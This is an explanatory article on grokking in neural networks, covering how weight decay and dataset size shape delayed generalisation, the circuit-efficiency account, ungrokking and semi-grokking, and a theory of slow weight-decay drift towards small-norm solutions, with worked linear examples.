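# How weight decay and oversampling of hard-to-memorise examples affect grokking

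## What grokking is and what weight decay does

Grokking is a late jump in a neural network's accuracy on examples it never trained on. The network first fits its training data almost perfectly but does no better than chance on unseen examples. With further training, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%, in the most extreme cases after a thousand times as many steps as the fitting took. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they found it by accident when they left a small network training far longer than engineers normally would.

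A network with many more weights (adjustable numbers) than training examples can reach perfect training accuracy in two ways. It can store the answer to each example separately, called a memorising solution, or compute the rule behind the answers, called a generalising solution. Both give the same answers on the training data, so it isn't obvious why a network that has already memorised the examples would switch to a generalising solution much later in training.

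People who study grokking often say that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, makes it more likely. They often say the same of training data with many facts that follow from other facts and are hard to memorise one by one. Whether either claim is true depends a good deal on what "more likely" means.

### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks to fill in tables, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku. Each cell of a table is an equation a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation on two symbols. In addition modulo 97, for instance, c is the remainder when a + b is divided by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. Other tables used subtraction, division, various polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects (S5). The network receives every number as a bare symbol, with no digits or order, so it can learn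 how 12 and 13 are related only from the equations.

The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. For each run, the researchers trained the network on a random fraction of the cells and kept the rest as a test set, which they call the validation set. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside its symbol tables. With half the table used for training, it had more than eighty weights per training equation, which gave it plenty of room to memorise.

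Their best-known run trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to catch up. The test loss, a finer measure of error, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

That run used no weight decay and had a budget of a million steps, to show how long generalisation can take to begin. Most of the paper's other experiments used a decay strength of 1 and a budget of 100,000 steps. So the picture most people have in mind when they think of grokking shows a late jump without weight decay.

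The delay depended heavily on how much of the table was used for training. On S5, when training used 25–30% of the cells, cutting that share by one percentage point raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set barely changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the training and test accuracy curves moved closer together. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise within the training budget at any training fraction up to 95%.

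Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a law to 384 configurations of a simpler kind of network on modular arithmetic, in which doubling the data cuts the time to generalisation to about a quarter. Applied to S5, that law would predict that reducing the training data from 30% to 29% of the table delays generalisation by roughly 7%, far less than Power and colleagues saw. The tasks and networks differ, but the gap suggests that the delay grows especially fast near the smallest dataset from which a network can generalise.

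Grokking also depends on which examples are in the training set, not just how many. Addition gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), and a random half-and-half split puts about half of these mirror pairs on opposite sides. For many test questions, the network has therefore already trained on the same sum with the numbers swapped. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, kept both members of each mirror pair on the same side of the split and changed nothing else. Test accuracy stayed low across ten random seeds. When they let some of the pairs separate again, grokking gradually came back.

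In the original paper, Power and colleagues compared training methods on S5. They tried different learning rates, larger and smaller batches, several kinds of added noise, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay, and plotted each method's best test accuracy within 100,000 steps against the training fraction. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights back towards their random starting values, instead of towards zero, also helped, though less. The team concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains part of the benefit but not all of it.

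This is good evidence that weight decay lets a network generalise from less data within a fixed budget, but it doesn't measure the delay.

### Why training goes on after 100% accuracy

Training does not act on accuracy directly. For each possible answer the network produces a score, the logit, and the answer with the highest logit is its prediction. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

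$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on a training example is $-\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer $c$. Training makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose there are 97 possible answers and the correct one leads each of the other 96 by a gap of m. The loss is then $\ln(1 + 96e^{-m})$. Any gap above zero gives a correct prediction, so accuracy is 100% throughout, but the loss varies enormously:

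| Gap m | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.8% | 3.59 |
| 5 | 100% | 61% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.004 |
| 20 | 100% | almost 1 | 0.0000002 |

The loss stays above zero for any finite gap between the correct answer's logit and the others. Once every training answer is right, the network can therefore always lower the loss by scaling up all its logits, which it can do most easily by making its weights bigger. In a plain network with two layers of weights and no constant terms, increasing every weight by 10% increases every logit by 21%, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

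Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear classifier keeps training after it reaches zero errors, the direction of its weights drifts towards the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. The drift is extremely slow, and it can improve the classifier even while the loss on held-out data is rising. The theorem doesn't explain grokking in transformers, which aren't linear classifiers, but it does show that a model can keep learning after it reaches perfect training accuracy. Numerical precision limits this process, because very large logits eventually cause rounding errors in the softmax, as *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes.

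### How weight decay works

Weight decay pushes the other way. The usual measure of how large a network's weights are is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, written $\|\theta\|$. The older way to keep it down is to add an L2 penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to any single weight is λ times that weight. Each step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η therefore subtracts η × λ × weight in addition to the usual correction, so larger weights lose proportionally more.

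Most grokking experiments use a different training method, Adam, which divides each weight's correction by a running estimate of how large its corrections have been. With an L2 penalty inside the loss, Adam divides the penalty as well, and weights with large corrections end up shrinking less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, fixed this by taking the shrinkage out of the loss and applying it separately. The result, AdamW, is the standard form today:

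$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot (\text{Adam's correction}) - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

The effect of a given λ depends on which formula is used. Loshchilov and Hutter's formula multiplies the weights by (1 − λ) at each step, without the learning rate, so λ = 1 would erase the existing weights in one step. The version above, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives, multiplies λ by the learning rate, so λ = 1 is far milder. Power and colleagues used λ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001, so each step removed a thousandth of every weight. With no other updates, a weight would halve in about 700 steps.

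Early in training the loss is high, and the updates that reduce it are much larger than this small, steady shrinkage. Later, as the gap grows from 10 to 20, the pressure from the loss to widen it further drops by a factor of about 22,000, while the pull of weight decay stays in proportion to the weights. At some point the two forces cancel, and the weights stop growing.

The cancellation leaves some error behind. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a different loss, squared error, in a simplified setting where the network's features stay fixed. They showed that with weight decay, some training error always remains. They argue that in a real network, where features can change, this remaining error keeps training going after the network has fit the training data.

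### Four outcomes as weight decay rises

Increasing λ does not always produce more grokking. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), an interactive article by a team at Google, uses a simple task to show why. The input is a string of thirty random 1s and 0s, and the network must report whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. A network that has learnt the rule ignores the other twenty-seven digits, while one that is memorising its 1,200 training strings uses them to tell the strings apart.

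The team trained over a thousand small networks on this task, nine for each combination of settings. With too little weight decay, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise. With more, they memorised first and generalised later, which is grokking. With more still, training and test loss fell together, so generalisation was not noticeably delayed, and with too much, the networks learnt nothing.

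In the grokking runs, the weights changed much more gradually than the test accuracy. Most of them moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one, and test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the distracting digits. Training loss rose slightly before the jump, because as the weights shrank, the network's predictions became less confident.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) gives the same four outcomes exact boundaries, with its own names for them:

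| Outcome | Name in the paper | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising only | Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Delayed generalisation | Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
| Immediate generalisation | Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 |
| No learning | Confusion | No | No | – |

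The paper maps training outcomes on small addition and permutation tasks across learning rates and weight decays. Grokking occurs between the settings where the model generalises immediately and those where it memorises. The paper concludes that grokking looks like a symptom of badly tuned settings.

The Google sequence probably doesn't carry over fully to other tasks. Pearce and colleagues used an L1 penalty for the thirty-digit task, which shrinks every weight by the same amount regardless of size and so drives useless weights to zero. That suits a problem where nine tenths of the input is noise. Pracher and colleagues used the ordinary L2 penalty on modular addition, in a grid of 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and got a different result with strong decay. Past a critical strength, the networks still fitted the training data but no longer generalised, and past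 a higher one they could not even fit the training data. On that evidence, raising λ beyond the grokking range can lead back to memorising only, without necessarily producing immediate generalisation first.

### Three meanings of "more likely to grok"

With four possible outcomes, "weight decay makes grokking more likely" could mean any of these:

1. Test accuracy is more likely to become high at all within the training budget.
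2. Test accuracy is more likely to become high after a delay.
3. The delay is shorter.

Only the second is about grokking in the strict sense, and the others can conflict with it. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, a transformer learning modular addition with enough dropout generalised in under 1,000 steps, and grokking disappeared. That is a success for anyone who wants a network that generalises, even though it means one fewer case of grokking.

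A sweep in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) shows that weight decay can affect both whether a model groks and how soon, but that the two don't always change together. The task was arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength. No runs grokked at λ = 0.001 or 0.01, all ten did at each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, three did at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 made the runs grok sooner without changing how many did. The three runs that grokked at 2.0 took far longer than those at 1.0.

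The training budget also affects whether a run counts as generalising. Under the 100,000-step limit in the table of outcomes, the division run of Power and colleagues would count as memorising only, because its test accuracy had barely changed by then. In any experiment that stops early, a method that only speeds up generalisation will therefore seem to make it more likely. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) separates the speed of generalisation from its likelihood in a mathematical model. In that model, delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay, while regularisation can change the length of the delay or make the target accuracy unreachable.

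### The double claim

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2024) argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the "odds of grokking are improved the more the NN is regularized". Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Branwen gives two examples. One is oversampling implied data, meaning facts that follow from other facts in the training set, which the network cannot easily memorise. The other is weight decay, which he considers particularly effective because larger weights make it easier for a network to encode information and so memorise the training data.

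He presents this as a summary of other people's work and links to their papers for each part. For the part about implied data, he links only to Wang et al. (2024). The essay has the confidence label "unlikely", but that presumably refers to its main proposal, a speculative way of training very large networks at high learning rates.

The summary leaves a lot open. "Odds of grokking" could have any of the three meanings. "Oversampling" could mean showing the network the same implied facts more often or giving it new ones, and repeated facts may well become easier to memorise. It is also unusual to call a change in the training data "regularisation", since the word normally refers to something done to the weights or to the training procedure. The argument about storage connects the two halves of the summary. If Branwen is right, weight decay reduces the room a network has for storing answers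 one by one, and implied facts increase the number of answers it would have to store.

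## The view that weight decay favours the solution needing smaller weights

The best-known explanation of why weight decay leads to grokking is that a rule can produce the right answers with smaller weights than a stored list of answers can. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still includes it among the main explanations of grokking.

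On this view, the network contains two circuits, parts of the network that each carry out one computation. One memorises and the other generalises, and the network's logits are the sum of their contributions. Strengthening either circuit lowers the loss but increases the weight norm, which weight decay tends to reduce.

Weight decay favours the circuit that produces larger logits for a given weight norm, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, the network can keep the same training loss with smaller weights by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Gradient descent with weight decay moves the weights in that direction. Test accuracy rises as this happens, while training accuracy stays at 100% because both circuits get the training examples right.

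On this view, grokking needs three things:

1. The network can form both a circuit that generalises and a circuit that only memorises, and either one can fit the training data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

If the memorising circuit is more efficient, the network memorises and does not go on to generalise. If the memorising and generalising circuits form at the same speed, the network generalises immediately, without grokking.

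### A hundred examples and one shared weight

*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, by Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses a simple reason why generalising would need less weight norm than memorising. A generalising circuit uses the same weights for every example, while a memorising circuit needs separate norm for each one.

A linear model with 101 weights makes the difference easy to calculate. There are 100 training examples, each with a target of 1, and the output on example i is

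$$\text{output}_i = m_i + g$$

The private weight $m_i$ affects only example $i$, while the shared weight $g$ affects every example. A new example's private weight is still zero because training never changed it, so the output for that example is just $g$.

Any weights with $m_i + g = 1$ for every $i$ fit the training data exactly. Pure memorising sets every $m_i$ to 1 and $g$ to 0, which gives a squared norm of 100 and an output of 0 on a new example. Pure generalising sets $g$ to 1 and every $m_i$ to 0, which gives a squared norm of 1 and an output of 1 on every example.

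The fit with the smallest norm mixes memorising and generalising. By symmetry, all the private weights have the same value m, so this fit minimises $100m^2 + g^2$ subject to $m + g = 1$. At the minimum g = 100m, so g = 100/101 and m = 1/101. The squared norm is about 0.99, slightly below the value of 1 for pure generalising. The fit includes a little memorising because the penalty squares each weight, so very small weights add almost nothing to it.

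With n examples instead of 100, the same calculation gives g = n/(n + 1):

| Examples | Squared norm, memorising only | Squared norm, generalising only | Shared weight g in the least-norm fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.9999 |

Each extra example adds 1 to the squared norm of memorising and nothing to that of the rule.

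### Which optimisers leave work for weight decay

Plain gradient descent from zero converges directly to the least-norm fit. At the start, every output is 1 too low. Each private weight is corrected only by its own example, while the shared weight is corrected by all 100, so g grows 100 times as fast as any $m_i$. All the errors shrink together, so this ratio holds until training stops at g = 100/101. The model generalises immediately, without a memorising phase or weight decay. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) shows more generally that on least-squares problems with many exact fits, gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm.

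An optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount reaches a different solution. Adam does roughly this early in training, because it rescales each correction. All 101 weights rise together until each reaches one half and the training error is zero. The squared norm is then about 25, and a new example gets an output of 0.5. From there, only weight decay can improve the solution. Under plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty, it would slowly shrink the private weights while the shared weight rose to compensate.

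AdamW would not favour the generalising solution in this example, which is a problem for this view because most grokking experiments use AdamW. If every step uses all the examples, AdamW applies the same normalised correction to all 101 weights and then shrinks them all by the same fraction, so they stay equal however long training lasts. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) suggests a more general reason, proving that AdamW can converge only to points that satisfy the optimality conditions of a problem with a limit on the largest single weight, not on the sum of squares. Pure memorising and pure generalising both have a largest weight of 1, so they are equal by that measure, and the half-and-half fit has the lowest value of all.

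The example is therefore a good guide to which solution a small norm favours, but not to how AdamW reaches that solution in a transformer. A transformer's weight norm does fall during grokking under AdamW, so the symmetry that stalls the linear model must break there, by a mechanism that the efficiency account doesn't include.

### The formal model

Varma and colleagues built a simple model of the competition between a generalising circuit and a memorising one. Each circuit is a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength, $w_G$ for the generalising circuit and $w_M$ for the memorising one. On training inputs, both circuits raise the logit of the right answer. On test inputs, the generalising circuit raises the logit of the right answer and the memorising circuit raises that of a wrong one. The prediction on a test input therefore flips from wrong to right when $w_G$ overtakes $w_M$,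 even if both strengths change smoothly.

Each table also has a norm, $P_G$ or $P_M$, which is the norm the circuit needs at strength 1. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\left(w_G^{1/\kappa}P_G\right)^2 + \left(w_M^{1/\kappa}P_M\right)^2\right]$$

Here α is the strength of weight decay and κ describes how output grows with norm. In a plain network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. Making a circuit w times as strong therefore requires $w^{1/\kappa}$ times the norm.

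The researchers proved that the best mixture depends on κ. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the strength. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some, in the proportion

$$w \propto P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The model with 101 weights is the case κ = 1. Memorising has a norm of 10 and generalising has a norm of 1, so the formula gives a ratio of 1 to 100, which matches the direct calculation.

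For their simulation they set $P_G$ = 1, $P_M$ = 2 and κ = 1.2, which makes the generalising circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one at the optimum. To make the generalising circuit slow to learn, they wrote each circuit's strength as a product of two factors, which gradient descent adjusted separately. The correction to each factor is proportional to the other factor, so both grow slowly when they start small. One factor of each pair started at zero. The other started at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising circuit, so the generalising circuit's strength at first grew 40,000 times more slowly.

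The simulated network memorised its data, and $w_G$ began to grow noticeably around step 2,500. It then replaced $w_M$ while the total norm fell, and the test loss dropped late, as in real grokking. The test loss never fell when the researchers raised $P_G$ to 4, and it fell along with the training loss when they gave both circuits the same starting values.

This shows that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking, and Varma and colleagues claim only that for it. The numbers don't carry over to real networks. In the online discussion of *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a team member wrote that they had expected norm and logits to follow the power law with κ in practice, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it.

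### The critical dataset size

The account's most testable predictions concern the amount of data. If a trained network already answers a newly added training example correctly, its weights can stay as they are. Otherwise they have to change to fit the example, which takes extra norm. A generalising circuit gets new examples right, so its efficiency doesn't depend on dataset size, whereas a memorising circuit gets nearly all of them wrong and becomes less efficient as the dataset grows.

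Storing the answers to a handful of examples should take less weight norm than implementing a rule as elaborate as modular addition, but storing thousands should take more. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two solutions are equally efficient.

The linear model shows the crossing if the shared weight is scaled by a fifth, making the output $m_i + g/5$. The rule alone then needs g = 5, a squared norm of 25, however many examples there are. Memorising n examples takes a squared norm of n, so the two are equal at a critical size of 25 examples. The least-norm fit gets a fraction n/(n + 25) of its output from the rule, which is a sixth with 5 examples, half with 25, and four fifths with 100.

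The strength of weight decay doesn't appear in that fraction. A higher λ shrinks the outputs, but the way to produce any given output with the smallest weights always has the same proportions. Varma and colleagues predict the same for real networks. As long as there is some weight decay, its exact strength should not change the critical dataset size, although it can change how long grokking takes.

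On this account, adding some weight decay to a network that had none can determine whether it eventually generalises, and so whether it groks. Adding more should only change how soon it generalises, at least until the decay is strong enough to stop the network learning at all.

### Measuring the two efficiencies

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible equations. They tested efficiency first, which required networks that contained only one kind of circuit. To get networks that only memorised, they gave the training equations random answers, so there was no rule to find. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the known algorithm for modular addition.

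As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a logit of a given size as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks did not.

Results varied a lot between random seeds, and at the extremes memorising was more efficient than generalising. The critical dataset size therefore differs from run to run. Networks trained on random answers may also memorise differently from networks learning real addition, a concern the team raised in the online discussion.

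### Ungrokking

If the critical dataset size is real, grokking should be reversible. When a network that generalises loses most of its training data and continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising those examples takes a smaller weight norm than implementing the rule, so weight decay should favour memorising. The researchers called this reversal ungrokking.

They trained networks on the full table and then continued training them on random subsets of it. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 equations, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy collapsed on the smallest subsets and settled at middling values on mid-sized ones.

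In another sweep, they also varied the weight decay. Final test accuracy dropped steeply from high to near zero as the subsets got smaller, and the curves for different decay strengths almost coincided. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and in most of these the drop also came at the same dataset size for every decay strength.

The name is slightly inaccurate for these runs because the starting networks had not, strictly speaking, grokked. They had trained on every equation in the table, so there were no unseen equations on which to observe delayed generalisation. This doesn't weaken the test, which only requires a network that has learned the rule.

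The networks lost the rule even though it still fitted every remaining example. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, but these networks were given no new material. The loss is hard to explain unless something in training works against the rule.

In a control described in the online discussion, networks whose data stayed the same did not ungrok, even when training went on for much longer than grokking had taken. This counts against the idea that grokking is a random walk among equally good solutions, because a random walk that reached the rule should also be able to leave it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that stopped generalising after about ten million steps on their original data, but they had no weight decay, so the efficiency account makes no prediction about them.

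Ungrokking is the best evidence for the account, but it supports the importance of small weights more than it supports the idea of two competing circuits. Any theory in which weight decay leads training towards the smallest-norm fit also predicts ungrokking. The linear model does too, and it contains nothing most people would call a circuit.

### Semi-grokking

Close to the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows either one to take over completely or both to survive. If both survive, test accuracy should rise late but only part of the way, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

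They had trouble finding semi-grokking because grokking takes extremely long on small datasets and the critical size varies with the seed. They therefore trained ten networks at each of twenty sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 equations. Of these 200 runs, at least six clearly ended in semi-grokking. The example they show ended at 83% test accuracy.

Many other runs spent millions of steps at middling accuracy and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 equations reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Its accuracy then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect that training had produced a more efficient version of the generalising circuit. They also guess that many of the runs that ended in semi-grokking would have generalised fully with more time.

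So semi-grokking may often be a long but temporary stage before full generalisation. Either way, it is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory could be true without it.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, also saw partial late generalisation in transformers of width 64 (the model represents each symbol with 64 values) trained on 2,000 to 3,000 equations. However, they averaged the final accuracies over 11 seeds, so the result may look partial because some runs succeeded completely and others failed.

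Huang and colleagues found that transformers of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 equations, while those of width 32 needed 4,000. They also confirmed that larger models can memorise more. If spare room for storing answers kept a network from generalising, the larger models should have needed more data. The result fits an explanation based on the size of the weights each solution needs better than one based on available space.

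The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. Networks that began with the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 equations, whereas a network that began from random weights needed about 2,000 to do as well. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept. On small datasets, the networks that began with the rule also finished with a lower training loss than those that began from random weights. Training from scratch may therefore not reach the generalising solution even when it is the better one.

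### What happens inside a network during grokking

The efficiency account builds on *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the exact rule a transformer learns for modular addition. Their main network had one layer and trained on about 3,800 equations, 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, with weight decay λ = 1. It fitted the training data quickly and generalised after around 10,000 steps.

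The network turns addition into rotation, as if the numbers 0 to 112 were spaced evenly around a clock face. To add a and b, it turns the hand a places from 0 and then b more, and the answer is the number where the hand lands. After 112, the count returns to 0.

In the network, each number becomes the sine and cosine of an angle, $wa$ or $wb$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number k. The middle layers combine these using the standard identity

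$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. The last layer then gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when c is the right answer.

With a single value of k, called a frequency, too many wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies clearly separates it from the right answer. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network did worse than chance when the researchers removed all five from the logits, but its test loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

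The same five frequencies serve every equation in the table, much as the shared weight serves every example in the linear model.

Knowing the rule allowed Nanda and colleagues to measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, to see how well the rule worked by itself. They also removed those frequencies and calculated the loss on the training data, to see how well the memorised answers worked without the rule. Training fell into three phases:

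| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The training loss falls, even with the five frequencies removed. The test loss stays high. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The network comes to depend on the five frequencies for its training answers. The weight norm falls, while training and test loss stay flat. |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | The test loss drops suddenly, and the weight norm drops sharply. |

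The network has therefore learnt most of the rule well before the jump in test accuracy. The test loss stays high until then because the memorising circuit still adds wrong answers on unseen equations. By the clean-up phase, the rule can fit the training data by itself. The weights that store individual answers then do very little to lower the training loss, so weight decay shrinks them with almost nothing to oppose it. Test accuracy jumps once these weights no longer interfere with the rule's answers.

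Varma and colleagues saw the same order of events in a run they tracked with a similar measure. The logit from the generalising circuit passed the logit from the memorising circuit by step 1,500, but the test loss did not start to fall until step 3,500. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both logits grew while the weight norm fell, so both circuits were becoming more efficient. This doesn't fit the simple model, in which norm only moves from one fixed circuit to another.

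Weight decay also seems to matter before the clean-up. The weight norm was already falling while the circuit formed, and Nanda and colleagues found no sign that the rule formed in a typical run without weight decay. But all three seeds also grokked with dropout in place of weight decay, at rates of 0.2 and 0.5.

An L1 penalty never produced grokking, even though it also keeps weights small. The researchers tried only three strengths, so the result isn't conclusive. They suggest that an L1 penalty pushes the network to use a few neurons heavily, while the rotation algorithm spreads the computation over many. If so, which solution counts as "smaller" depends on how the penalty measures size. AdamW creates the same complication in the linear model.

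Their experiments with other moduli partly support the efficiency account. Networks trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 401, about 48,000 equations, generalised immediately at all six decay strengths tested, from λ = 0.3 to 8. Networks trained on 30% of the table modulo 53, only about 840 equations, never generalised at λ = 1 but grokked at λ = 5.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising so few equations takes little norm, so stronger decay is needed to favour the rule. That is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the strength of decay has no effect on the critical dataset size. The networks at λ = 1 may just have needed more time. The evidence for the prediction comes from ungrokking, where the networks had already learned the rule. For a network that starts from scratch on a small dataset, stronger decay could still determine whether it generalises in any practical amount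 of training time.

### What the account leaves unexplained

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and describe its reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation. Networks can grok without weight decay, as one did in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that reached generalising solutions without weight decay while their norm kept rising. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself favours generalising circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay, but they did not test this.

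Treating the circuits as separate is also an idealisation. On the podcast AXRP (2024), Vikrant Varma called the assumption that they are independent "completely unrealistic". In real networks the two solutions share many of the same weights. He defended the model, saying it still makes good predictions.

The largest gap in this account is that it explains why a network would end up with the generalising solution, but not why it memorises first. In the simulation, the delay in generalising comes from a starting value of 0.005 that the researchers chose, and the paper lists the real cause as an open question.

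There are two plausible explanations for the delay. Nanda and colleagues point out that each step of an algorithm is useful only once the other steps exist, so early progress on any one of them barely lowers the loss. Dmitry, in the discussion with Kaarel, argues that storing one answer takes roughly one weight, which training can find quickly. Neither idea predicts how long the delay should be.

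Networks do not always memorise before they generalise. In most of the networks that Dmitry and Nina Rimsky trained on modular addition, generalisation rose sharply long before training accuracy reached 50%. If the rule also needs a smaller weight norm than memorising in those networks, that difference alone does not produce a grokking delay.

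## The view that weight decay slowly moves a fitted network towards small weights

The efficiency account does not explain why a network memorises first, or how long the change to the generalising solution takes. A closely related explanation addresses both. A network with more weights than training examples can fit its data perfectly with many different settings of its weights. Training quickly reaches one of these settings, often one close to where it started. Weight decay then moves the network along the set of perfect fits towards smaller weights. This effect is weak, so the second phase takes a long time, of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay.

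The set of perfect fits can be very large. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, measured it for a small network learning addition modulo 17, after the network had fitted its training data but before it generalised. The network had 6,528 weights and produced 2,686 output numbers on the training set. That left 3,842 independent directions in which the weights could move slightly without changing any training output. The training loss does not push the weights in these directions, so only weight decay moves them that way.

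### The time course of the worked example

The linear model has 100 private weights and one shared weight g, which is also its output on a new example. It is simple enough that we can follow the whole drift. Suppose training starts from the half-and-half fit, with every weight at one half, and continues by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) with an L2 penalty.

To keep the fit, g can rise only if every private weight falls by the same amount. This trade lowers the norm, because it shrinks 100 weights and increases one. With n examples, the part of the weight decay that points along this line gives

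$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \lambda\left(\frac{n}{n+1} - g\right)$$

The shared weight therefore approaches its least-norm value, n/(n + 1), at rate λ:

$$g(t) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \left(\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1}{2}\right)e^{-\lambda t}$$

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η. For n = 100 and η = 0.001, the drift looks like this:

| Time t | Steps at λ = 1 | Steps at λ = 0.1 | Each private weight | Shared weight g | Squared norm |
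|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25.3 |
| 1/λ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 2/λ | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| 2.5/λ | 2,500 | 25,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 5/λ | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If an answer counts as correct when the output is at least 0.95, test accuracy is zero until about t = 2.5/λ and then jumps to 100%, although g changes smoothly throughout. Without weight decay, g stays at one half.

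The formula is exact only in the limit of small λ, because weight decay also keeps the training outputs slightly below 1. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, this shortfall is only about 1% at λ = 1.

The number of examples affects where the drift ends but not its rate. With 19 examples or fewer, g never reaches 0.95. With 20 examples, g reaches 0.95 after a time of 5.2/λ, compared with 2.5/λ for 100 examples and 2.3/λ for a very large number. Real networks also take longest to generalise when the dataset is close to the smallest from which they can generalise, though their delays vary far more with dataset size than these times do.

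### The theorem on two phases

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the same two phases occur in a wide class of models. They consider a training loss F(w), where w is the list of all the weights, and gradient flow with weight decay:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w$$

They compare this path with the one the weights would take from the same starting point without weight decay, and let λ shrink towards zero.

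The first result is that, over any fixed stretch of time, the training paths with and without weight decay become identical as λ shrinks to zero. When λ is small, the network therefore first goes where training without weight decay would have taken it. That end point is $w_0^*$, and M is the connected set of equally good solutions around it.

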